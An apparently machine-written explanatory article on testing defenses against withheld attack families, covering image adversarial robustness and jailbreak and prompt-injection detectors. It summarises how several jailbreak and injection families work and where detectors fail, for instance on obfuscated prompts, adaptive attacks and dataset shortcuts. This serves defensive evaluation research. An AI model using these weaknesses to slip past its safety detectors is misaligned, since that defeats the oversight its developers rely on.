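# Testing defenses on withheld attack families, and keeping the withheld attacks valid under repeated use

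## What a test on withheld attacks is meant to show

Attackers can deliberately cause machine-learning models to fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes altered images that have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and have sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. In a jailbreak of a language model, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

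A defense is anything developers add to make such attacks fail. Defenses are hard to test because some of the attacks that matter most will be invented after the defense goes into use. Researchers can partly address this by withholding some known attacks while they build the defense, then scoring the finished defense on them.

### Attacks, defenses and data

Any claim about a defense depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and is trying to achieve. The most common threat model for images gives the attacker full access to the classifier and lets them change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Researchers call an attack within this limit an L-infinity attack, after the norm that measures the largest single change. An L-infinity attack of size 8 can change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An L2 attack has a limit on the Euclidean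 length of the change, and an L1 attack has a limit on the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, covers twelve jailbreak families. Some append an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Others translate the request into Zulu, break it into pieces, reword it persuasively, or have a second language model keep refining it until the target model complies.

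The standard defense for image classifiers is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer alters images to fool the current model, then trains the model to label them correctly. Language-model developers often also add a detector, a separate classifier that flags suspicious prompts. Researchers score image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right after an attacker alters them, and compare it with clean accuracy, the share it gets right on unaltered inputs. For language models, they usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

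Machine-learning practice also divides data by role. Researchers use training data to set the model's parameters and development data to make other choices, such as where to set a detector's alarm threshold or which of several versions to keep. They should use test data only to score the result. Researchers usually divide the data at random, which puts every large attack family in all three portions, so the test contains no new kind of attack. A leave-one-threat-out test divides the data by family instead. Researchers withhold one family from all training and tuning, score the defense on it, and repeat the process for each family.

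### Three claims about a defense

A paper that calls its defense robust may mean that the defense resists new examples of the attacks it trained on, attack families absent from its training, or adaptive attacks, which an attacker builds to beat the defense after studying it.

A random split can only support the claim about familiar attacks, and accuracy on unseen families can be much lower. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned a small language model to detect prompt injection. On a random split, the detector labelled every test prompt correctly. Akhi then withheld three types of attack from training: obfuscated text (encoded or reversed, for instance), instructions split across two variables, and attacks in languages other than English. Accuracy dropped to 75.5%, on a test where a rule that called every prompt malicious would have scored 66%. Even 75.5%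 overstates how well the detector handles unseen attacks, because about two fifths of the test attacks belonged to types it had trained on. In a repeat of the experiment, it caught all of those. It caught fewer than half of the withheld attacks, and the rate varied widely by type, from 88% for split instructions to 18% for obfuscated prompts.

Akhi also ran a published detector from the company Protect AI on the same prompts, without retraining it. The detector scored 93.6% and caught all 300 obfuscated attacks. Akhi thinks Protect AI's training data probably covered more types of attack. If so, obfuscation was withheld from the other detector but not from Protect AI's, and Protect AI's better score is evidence only about familiar attacks. Whether a family is withheld depends on the particular defense and its history, so it can't be determined from the test set alone.

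Testing on a withheld family supports a claim about unseen families only to the extent that the withheld family resembles the attacks that come next. It cannot establish that a defense resists an attacker who studies it, because the withheld attack was designed without that defense in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses and exceeded 90% attack success on most of them, though most of the 12 were originally reported to have rates near zero.

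The distinction is a little less clear for images than for text. An image attack is usually a procedure that the researcher runs again on each model, so it adjusts to the model's weights even if nobody has redesigned it around the defense. Jailbreak suites often consist of finished prompts. *Beyond AUROC*, for example, reuses suffixes from an earlier release without optimizing them further. A good score against finished prompts is therefore weaker evidence than a good score against a procedure that searches for the model's mistakes. If a defense fails on a withheld family, an attacker who studies the defense can use that family, so one failure counts against both of the more ambitious claims.

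### The first ImageNet-UA study

Much of the case for testing this way comes from work on image classifiers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) observed that most defenses were trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks and then scored on the same attacks. To show why this misleads, they gave the example of advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

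Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 models against 8 attacks, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. In the study's 2020 revision, their ImageNet-UA benchmark lets a defense's designers know about the L-infinity and L2 attacks and reserves the other six for testing. The six are L1; Elastic, which warps the image; JPEG, which alters the image's compressed representation instead of its pixels; Fog and Snow, which simulate weather with a fog pattern or snowflakes optimized to cause errors; and Gabor, which overlays a striped noise texture. Kang and colleagues advise against adversarial training on any of these six before an ImageNet-UA evaluation, but encourage training on other attacks.

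Comparing such different attacks takes some care. A warp and a snowfall have no common unit of size, and a narrow range of sizes can mislead: an L2-trained model looked well defended against small elastic warps and did badly against large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore test each attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ and scale the result:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

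The numerator adds up the accuracy of the model $M$ under attack, and the denominator adds up the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved at the same sizes. A score of 42 therefore means that the model achieved 42% of what a defender who knew the attack in advance could achieve, not that it got 42% of images right. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short summary of the study, a score near 100 would mean that the model performed about as well as such a defender. A defense's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the six reserved attacks.

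The table gives the results for L-infinity training of increasing strength.

| Size of L-infinity attack in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on L-infinity | Average score on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
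| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to size 4, the scores on the trained attack and the reserved attacks rise together, so some of what the model learns about L-infinity attacks carries over. After that they diverge. Between size 8 and size 32, the score on the trained attack rises from 82.6 to 88.1, while the average on the reserved attacks falls from 42.2 to 31.8. That average is almost as low as it was after training at size 1, and clean accuracy is 15 points lower. The loss of clean accuracy accounts for part of the fall, because a model that misclassifies more ordinary images will also misclassify more attacked ones. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since between sizes 8 and 32 clean accuracy dropped by about a ninth and the reserved average by a quarter. A developer who measured only the L-infinity score would have kept strengthening the training well after it had started making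 the model worse against other attacks.

Training on more attacks at once did not work well. When Kang and colleagues trained a model against L-infinity and L1 together, it did worse than models trained against either one alone, except at small L1 sizes. The jointly trained models fitted their training images but did poorly on new ones. Training against L2 alone helped more, but the best average score on the withheld attacks was 50.7, about half of what a model could have reached if those attacks had been known in advance.

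### Robustness as an average over attackers

The 2019 study measured robustness to unforeseen attacks without saying exactly what the quantity was. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues supplied a definition in 2023, when they rewrote the paper under the same title with a larger set of attacks. The unforeseen robustness of a classifier $f$ is its expected accuracy over a distribution of adversaries:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[\min_{x'\in S^{A}_{x}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right]$$

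Unforeseen robustness is a classifier's average score over images and adversaries. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and an adversary $A$ drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal{A}$, the set $S^{A}_{x}$ contains every altered version of $x$ that $A$ can produce. The classifier scores 1 if it labels all of them correctly and 0 otherwise. Defenders may not use any adversary that belongs to the test distribution.

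Nobody can sample $\mathcal{A}$ because it includes attacks that no one has invented, in proportions that no one knows. Kaufmann and colleagues replace it with eight attacks, weighted equally, and leave eleven others for tuning defenses. This makes the score easy to compute, but how well it reflects performance on future attacks depends on how closely the eight resemble them. Using more test images makes the average over the eight more precise but doesn't show how close that resemblance is.

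The formula is also limited because it takes the worst case only within each adversary's repertoire and averages across adversaries, whereas a real attacker can pick the family that works best. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern image classifier with no adversarial training, averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, with 39.1% against elastic warps and zero against the JPEG attack. Against an attacker who can use the JPEG attack, the relevant accuracy is zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a defense will fare against someone looking for its weak points, though it is a reasonable guide to how it will fare against a new family that arrives without regard to them.

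The image results are now mostly of historical interest. The 2019 study used ResNet-50, an older classifier, and by 2023 ConvNeXt-V2-large was already ahead of a ResNet-50 with L-infinity training, which averaged 10.0%. Among the ResNet-50 models, L2 training still beat L-infinity training after the attacks changed, at 13.9%.

### The same test for language models

Researchers now run versions of the test on language-model defenses, though often as a supplement to the main results. Three papers from 2026 put it in an appendix, and they withhold rather different things. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that trick a model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions. It tests its detector, AdvGuard, on four attack families in turn, leaving each one out of both training and validation. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks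 on average, with no false alarms. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) withholds each family only when choosing the alarm threshold. It reports an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 at its standard setting.

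*AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a jailbreak defense on one group of harmful prompts at a time. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the defense rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on all three groups. Scores this close to perfect could mean that the defense has found something common to all attacks, but they could also mean that the families in the test were not very different from one another.

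### How the score loses its meaning

All of this assumes that the withheld attacks were new to the defense. That assumption fails if information about them leaks into the defense through its training data, pretraining or settings, and even a small leak is enough. Akhi moved 24 obfuscated and split prompts, 5% of the withheld attacks of those types, into the training set of more than 4,000 prompts. Accuracy on a test of the remaining attacks and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The detector had apparently learned to treat encoding itself as an attack, since the share it labelled correctly in a separate set of harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The gain still looked like generalization, because it held on attacks built from templates that the 24 examples did not contain.

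Reuse contamination is the upward bias that arises, even without leaked examples, when researchers choose or adjust defenses by their earlier results on the same withheld attacks. Suppose a developer compares the ImageNet-UA results of the twelve models that Kang and colleagues trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, and adopts the one with the best average on the six reserved attacks, a model trained against L2 attacks of one particular size. No reserved attack has entered its training, but the developer has now used the six attacks as development data. The model's average of 50.7 is the highest of the twelve, and some of its lead may come from a quirk of those six attacks that the next new attack will not share. With twelve models the bias is probably small, but it can grow if the developer repeatedly adjusts the chosen model and retests it on the same six attacks.

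## Deciding what counts as one attack family

The result of a leave-one-threat-out test depends on how researchers group attacks into families. If they count two very similar attacks as separate families, withholding one leaves the other in training, and the defense looks good at handling new attacks. If they merge the two, the score can fall even though neither the defense nor the attacks have changed.

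In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors to find attacks in network traffic records, withholding each of six attack families in turn, and set each alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless traffic would trigger it. Two of the families, denial-of-service (DoS) and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, overload a server until it stops responding. DDoS attacks use many machines at once. When Zaro withheld DDoS and left DoS in training, all four detectors caught practically every DDoS attack. In the reverse case, the two neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS attacks, while the two detectors built from decision trees caught about 98%.

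Training on one family can therefore help a detector catch another without the reverse being true, and this can vary between detectors. The overlap also has a large effect on the averages. One convolutional network caught an average of 25.8% of withheld attacks across the six families, but only 11.0% across the five other than DDoS. Its average would probably have been much lower if a researcher had treated DoS and DDoS as one family.

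### Five ways to draw the lines

Researchers have withheld attacks by name, by mechanism, by source dataset, by the tool that generated them and by date.

| What researchers withhold | What leaves the training data | What can stay in it |
|---|---|---|
| One named attack | Every example of that attack | Variants, and other attacks that work the same way |
| A mechanism | Every known attack that works that way | The same harmful goals, templates and data sources |
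| A source dataset | One collection, with its formatting and topics | The same kinds of attack from other collections |
| A generating tool | Everything that one program produced | Output of other programs that use the same method |
| Everything after a date | All later examples | Older examples of attacks still in use |

Withholding one named attack can be a hard test. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) takes ten successful jailbreak methods and trains classifiers on nine at a time. Their average accuracy on the tenth was typically under 70%, and often worse than random guessing. The test becomes much easier if the list contains closely related attacks. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* are versions of the same persuasive rewording, produced with different language models, so withholding any one of them would leave two in training.

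Withholding a mechanism comes closest to testing what most people care about, whether a defense can handle a new kind of attack. But jailbreaks often combine mechanisms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes most jailbreaks as composites of several techniques, such as an invented persona and a false claim of authority. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) files each attack under its dominant mechanism. A fixed rule like this makes the labels reproducible, but an attack's secondary techniques can still appear in other families.

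Attack tools are different from attack mechanisms, so *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) keeps automated attacks separate from its seven mechanism families. Two tools may search for prompts in much the same way, yet the AdvGuard study, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, groups its attacks by the tool or paper they came from. AdvGuard looks partly for runs of related queries within a session, and any tool that keeps rewording a request for the hidden instructions is likely to produce such a run. Its near-perfect score on withheld tools may mostly reflect this shared pattern. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well AdvGuard would detect an attack that needs only one query.

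Splitting the data by date avoids having to classify attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of time-stamped prompts for such splits. But a later attack need not be a new kind of attack. Zaro also trained detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. The convolutional network still caught 96.2% of attacks, compared with 99.9% on a random split. When Zaro withheld whole families from the same time-ordered data, the network caught 18.2%.

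Source labels are convenient because most collections already have them, but they don't always mean the same thing. *SoK* (2025) merges 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, and its source label can refer to a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method. Withholding one label at a time would therefore test different things in different rounds.

### Detectors that recognize the dataset

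The source of the prompts still matters. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was tested on withheld types of attack, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A detector tested this way can do well by learning what each dataset looks like.

Fomin measured how much this matters using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text such as the Enron email archive. The detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to score how malicious a prompt is.

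Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, dividing the prompts at random into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part had been the test set. Fomin then withheld one whole dataset at a time. Two datasets with the same setup count as one here, which makes 17 rounds. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts falsely flagged as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

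For Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets withheld. This means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one about 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the second. Across four models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when whole datasets were withheld. Results on single datasets varied far more. With the InjecAgent dataset withheld, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

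Fomin's explanation is that the probes partly learn to recognize datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognizes an Enron email can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against about 5.6% for chance. The one-sided datasets don't account for the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

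To find out which features the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature $j$ then gets a retention score:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset Fomin withholds. A value near 0 means the weight depended on one particular dataset, and a negative value means the feature counted toward the opposite label after retraining. Fomin treats any feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut. By this cutoff, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and moving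 it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Llama's share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%.

The retention score can't fully separate dataset markers from features that detect attacks. Mosscap is the main source of password-extraction attempts in the collection, so a feature that detected such attempts could also lose most of its weight when Mosscap was removed. The shortcut features also don't explain the gap by themselves. When Fomin deleted all 14 from the Llama probe, the AUC changed by 0.1 points because other features compensated for them.

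*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that probes learn surface patterns, in this case how harmful requests in the datasets tend to be worded. The probes scored above 98% on familiar datasets. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content in the harmful requests with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

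Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, penalizing features that reveal the dataset, and removing shortcut features. These changed overall accuracy on withheld datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, which would explain why it is hard to remove the dataset information without losing information about attacks.

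Fomin also compared withholding a dataset with withholding a whole category:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset withheld (%) | Accuracy, whole category withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Injections hidden in other content | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Most of the difference comes from plain harmful requests. The two datasets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce very similar activations in the model, so withholding one leaves a close substitute in training. For the other attacks, the difference was small on average. Fomin prefers to withhold single datasets, partly because results vary more within categories than between them. For example, AdvBench scored 90.8% and HarmBench 42.8%.

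That is a good argument for reporting results by dataset, but a weaker one for using the dataset as the unit. Withholding a dataset tests whether a detector copes with a new source, but the detector may have trained on the same kinds of attack. To support a claim about unseen kinds of attack, researchers need to withhold the whole category, and they should also take the test prompts from sources absent from training. If there are too few datasets to do both at once, they can run the two tests separately and report both results.

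### Families with parts in common

Even a careful grouping by mechanism assumes that the families are distinct. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, argue that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from older ones. They collected 32 papers on jailbreak attacks from November 2022 to November 2024 and used language models to extract the individual techniques, which they call skills. One such skill, presenting a harmful request as academic research, appears in more than one published attack.

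According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the pipeline extracted 16,901 skills and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397. To test whether later attacks were new, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks before August 15, 2024, then tried to express each skill in the later attacks as a weighted combination of dictionary entries. They needed only five to seven entries per skill on average. As they added more of the earlier attacks, their score for how well the dictionary explained later skills rose and then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, which they interpret as a sign that novelty is running out.

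They also used this idea to build a training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). It trains a model to refuse prompts that combine several skills in many different ways, instead of training on finished attacks as ordinary adversarial training does. They applied it to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, and it reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, without a large increase in refusals of harmless requests. An ASCoT-trained model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on most of the attack families, with a similar rate of needless refusals. Covering more skills in training helped, and Dabas and colleagues think this matters more than adding data.

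These results may mean that new attacks are partly predictable. If so, a defense trained on enough combinations of old techniques has a real chance of stopping next year's jailbreaks, and a good score on a withheld family is evidence that the defense has learned the underlying techniques. The ASCoT results support this best, because the model had to resist the unseen attacks. Reconstructing those attacks is a weaker test, because a dictionary of 397 general tactics, described in plain language, might fit almost any persuasive text after the fact. The dictionary also leaves a great deal unpredicted, since there are about 80 billion ways to choose five of its entries.

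A less favorable interpretation is that the withheld attacks were never very new. Researchers who publish jailbreaks read one another's papers, and the attacks after the cutoff span only about three months. Similarity over three months is weak evidence about attacks several years away, or about attackers who don't publish. If so, a leave-one-threat-out score on published jailbreaks mostly measures performance on variations of known attacks.

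Measurements of model activations suggest that attack families overlap moderately. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) computes a direction in the model's activations for each type of jailbreak. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The types therefore have something in common, but evidently not always enough for a detector trained on some types to detect a new one, given the poor accuracy on a tenth jailbreak after training on nine.

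The two readings are partly compatible. If most future attacks are variations on old ones, a defense's score on withheld variations is a fair forecast of its performance against most new attacks. The score gives almost no information about performance against a rare attack with an unfamiliar mechanism, which might do the most damage. Researchers can find out which kind of evidence they have by withholding related families together as well as one at a time. If the score on DDoS collapses when they withhold both DoS and DDoS from training, the good result with only DDoS withheld came from training on DoS.

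### Attacks the model has already read about

Most current defenses for language models start from a model that someone else pretrained on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. That text can include papers on jailbreaks, forum posts about them and the prompts themselves. Researchers can therefore remove a family from the data they use to train a detector and still test the detector on attacks that the pretraining text covered at length.

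Computer-vision researchers ran into this problem earlier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that adopting a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining dataset into the development process. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) finds that methods for handling new kinds of images did nearly as well as possible on images that the pretrained model already matched closely to their labels, but struggled on the rest. It recommends reporting results for the two groups separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) calls training from scratch the safest choice. That is rarely practical for a language-model defense, which gets most of its ability from pretraining.

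Using attacks that appeared after the model's release solves part of the problem. The model can't have memorized them, though it may have been trained on many similar ones. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found evidence of the same problem in forecasting. It tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pretrained models, on data from 2026, after all the models had been released. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on Wikipedia page views, where the best of them had 28% lower error on weekly data than the best classical method. Wikipedia page views also make up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the two main model families compared. When the models forecast the same series, the TimesFM models ranked ahead of the rival Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia data and by only 0.09 places elsewhere.

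Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test date removes memorization but not familiarity with the subject. Their evidence is indirect, since TimesFM might simply suit the sudden bursts in page-view data, but familiarity could easily affect jailbreak tests too. A model trained on hundreds of older role-play jailbreaks may still handle one written last week easily, even though the exact text is new.

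Familiarity from pretraining also helps the deployed defense, which will have the same pretraining, but it isn't evidence about attacks that nobody has written about yet. It can also distort comparisons between detectors. A detector with a newer base model may do better on a withheld family because the newer model's pretraining data covered that family more, even if the detector's training method is no better.

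### Checks before settling on the families

These checks can catch the more common kinds of overlap between training data and withheld attacks:

- Search for near-duplicates across all the data, harmless prompts included. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless. Zaro removed about 18% of the network records because they were duplicates or had contradictory labels.
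- Look for templates that appear in both training and test data. In Akhi's random split, which gave a perfect score, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. A simple remedy is to assign whole templates to one side or the other.
- Compare the attackers' goals as well as their methods. *Beyond AUROC* notes that one released set of jailbreaks repeats a single harmful request with different suffixes, which would let a detector succeed by recognizing the request. The study replaces it with 850 different requests and also tests those requests without their suffixes.
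- Withhold the harmless data that goes with the withheld attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) withholds one family of attacks on AI agents at a time, together with harmless sessions from the same computers. Otherwise a detector could learn what normal activity looks like on exactly the machines in the test.
- Compare the date when each attack first became public with the training cutoff of every pretrained model in the defense. If a developer hasn't disclosed the cutoff, the release date gives a safe upper limit, and researchers can add attacks that appeared after it, as Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, did with web exploits.

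## Running a leave-one-threat-out test step by step

Once researchers have chosen the attack families, they build the defense several times, leaving out a different family each time. The training is usually routine, but it is harder to keep the withheld family from influencing all the smaller decisions, such as when to stop training or where to set an alarm threshold.

### The procedure

Suppose there are $K$ attack families, $F_1,\dots,F_K$, and a list $\Lambda$ of candidate settings, such as learning rates or strengths of adversarial training. Benign data means ordinary inputs without attacks.

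1. Freeze the families, the candidate settings, the scoring rule and the minimum size of a family. Zaro, for instance, excluded two families that had only 36 and 11 network records. If researchers drop or merge families after seeing the scores, the average can rise with no change in the defense. A family that appears in the dataset but not in the results, with no reason given, is a warning sign.
2. Divide the benign data into separate portions for training, threshold setting and final scoring. If the last two overlap, the false-alarm rate will match its target very closely and then rise on new data.
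3. Pick a family $F_i$ and remove it from training, tuning, threshold setting and early stopping (ending training when a validation score stops improving). If part of it stays in, the score on $F_i$ will probably look like a score on familiar attacks.
4. Choose the settings on the remaining families. For each candidate, withhold one remaining family $F_j$, train on the others and score the result on $F_j$. Do this for every $j$ and keep the candidate with the best average. If researchers tune on $F_i$ instead, the score will tend to drop when someone repeats the tuning without it.
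5. Retrain with the chosen settings on every family except $F_i$, and reset the threshold if the defense is a detector. Without this step the defense has trained on one family too few and will probably score too low.
6. Score the retrained defense once on $F_i$ and once on the benign test data. If the researchers then change something and score it again, $F_i$ has become development data. The published numbers won't reveal this, so they should log every scoring run.
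7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every family and report every fold. An average can hide a family that the defense misses completely.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all families, $T_\lambda(S)$ the defense that comes from training on the families in $S$ with settings $\lambda$, and $s(f,F_j)$ the score of defense $f$ on family $F_j$. The chosen settings and the reported score for fold $i$ are

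$$\hat\lambda_i=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s\big(T_\lambda(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{F_i,F_j\}),\,F_j\big)$$

$$R_i=s\big(T_{\hat\lambda_i}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{F_i\}),\,F_i\big)$$

Each of the $K$ scores belongs to a different defense. Developers will normally train the deployed version on all $K$ families, so no fold tests that version directly. The scores are evidence about the method used to build the defense.

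### Leaks outside the training set

Some detectors use attack examples without training on them in the usual sense. MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Monitoring Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of the attacks from SAA, a family that adds an optimized suffix to the prompt. The researchers then replaced 200 of the reference prompts with prompts built like SAA, none of them from the test set, and MTK caught every SAA attack. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts made no difference.

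The tester therefore has to remove the withheld family from the reference examples too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also removes the family from the demonstrations shown to language models acting as detectors. Zaro uses only the training sample to compute the statistics for rescaling the data.

Settings are another route. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured the effect on image classifiers that are trained on several kinds of image, called domains, and then tested on a new one. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this problem, including Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which is meant to learn features that work in every domain. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between color and label changes between domains.

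| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain withheld in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM leads by 11.7 points when both methods choose their settings on the test domain, but the lead almost disappears when they don't. This happened even though each method could try only 20 settings and couldn't use the test domain for early stopping. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Across all seven datasets in the study, choosing settings on the test domain instead of on held-back training examples raised the accuracy of ordinary training by about two points.

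A leak of this kind can also favor the baseline that a new defense is compared with. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* compares its detector with a simpler one that measures how improbable the text is within a sliding window. For each withheld family, the study used whichever of five window widths worked best for the simpler detector on that family. With the new detector at its standard setting, the simpler detector's average F1 was 0.01 to 0.02 higher, and the choice of window could explain a lead that small.

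Freezing the list of candidate settings does not help if the list was based on earlier results on the withheld families. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that researchers can use what they know about the test data to narrow the settings in advance and still follow the selection rules exactly.

### What nested selection costs

Step 4 is called nested selection because it runs a smaller leave-one-out test inside each fold. With six families and ten candidate settings, choosing the settings takes $5 \times 10 = 50$ training runs per fold. The whole test therefore takes $6 \times 50 = 300$ inner runs plus 6 final ones. For $K$ families and $|\Lambda|$ candidate settings, the total is $K(K-1)|\Lambda| + K$.

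Researchers can skip half of the inner runs. Withholding DoS in the outer fold and botnets in the inner one leaves the same four families for training as the reverse, so one trained model can serve both folds. This reduces the total from 306 runs to 156, provided that the two runs are otherwise identical and neither family influenced early stopping. Repeating everything with several random seeds multiplies the number of runs. Zaro used five seeds, which would turn 306 runs into 1,530.

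For small detectors, this is quick. Zaro's main experiments took 76 minutes for all five seeds, though they used fixed settings and so needed no nested selection. For larger models, the compute required discourages people. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) needed 61 experiments to choose settings this way on five image datasets, and notes that recent methods rarely report such results because of the compute involved. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their full comparison.

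Nested selection may not find better settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when they chose settings using held-back examples from the training domains, and 63.8% when they chose them by withholding whole domains. But most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the gap is less than one percentage point.

One result suggests that nested selection may do better with attacks. In the 2019 ImageNet-UA study, the L-infinity training strength that scored best against L-infinity attacks did worse against the reserved attacks than weaker training did. Held-back examples of familiar attacks could not have revealed this, but a development attack of a different kind might have.

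### Cheaper designs

The table compares how much computation several designs require for six families and ten candidate settings, with one seed and a final retraining in each fold.

| Design | Training runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full nested selection | 306 | Cost |
| Settings chosen on held-back examples of the five training families | 66 | Favors settings that suit familiar attacks |
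| One development family per fold | 66 | The choice rests on a single family |
| Families withheld in pairs, in both outer and inner folds | 63 | Only three folds, and less varied training data |
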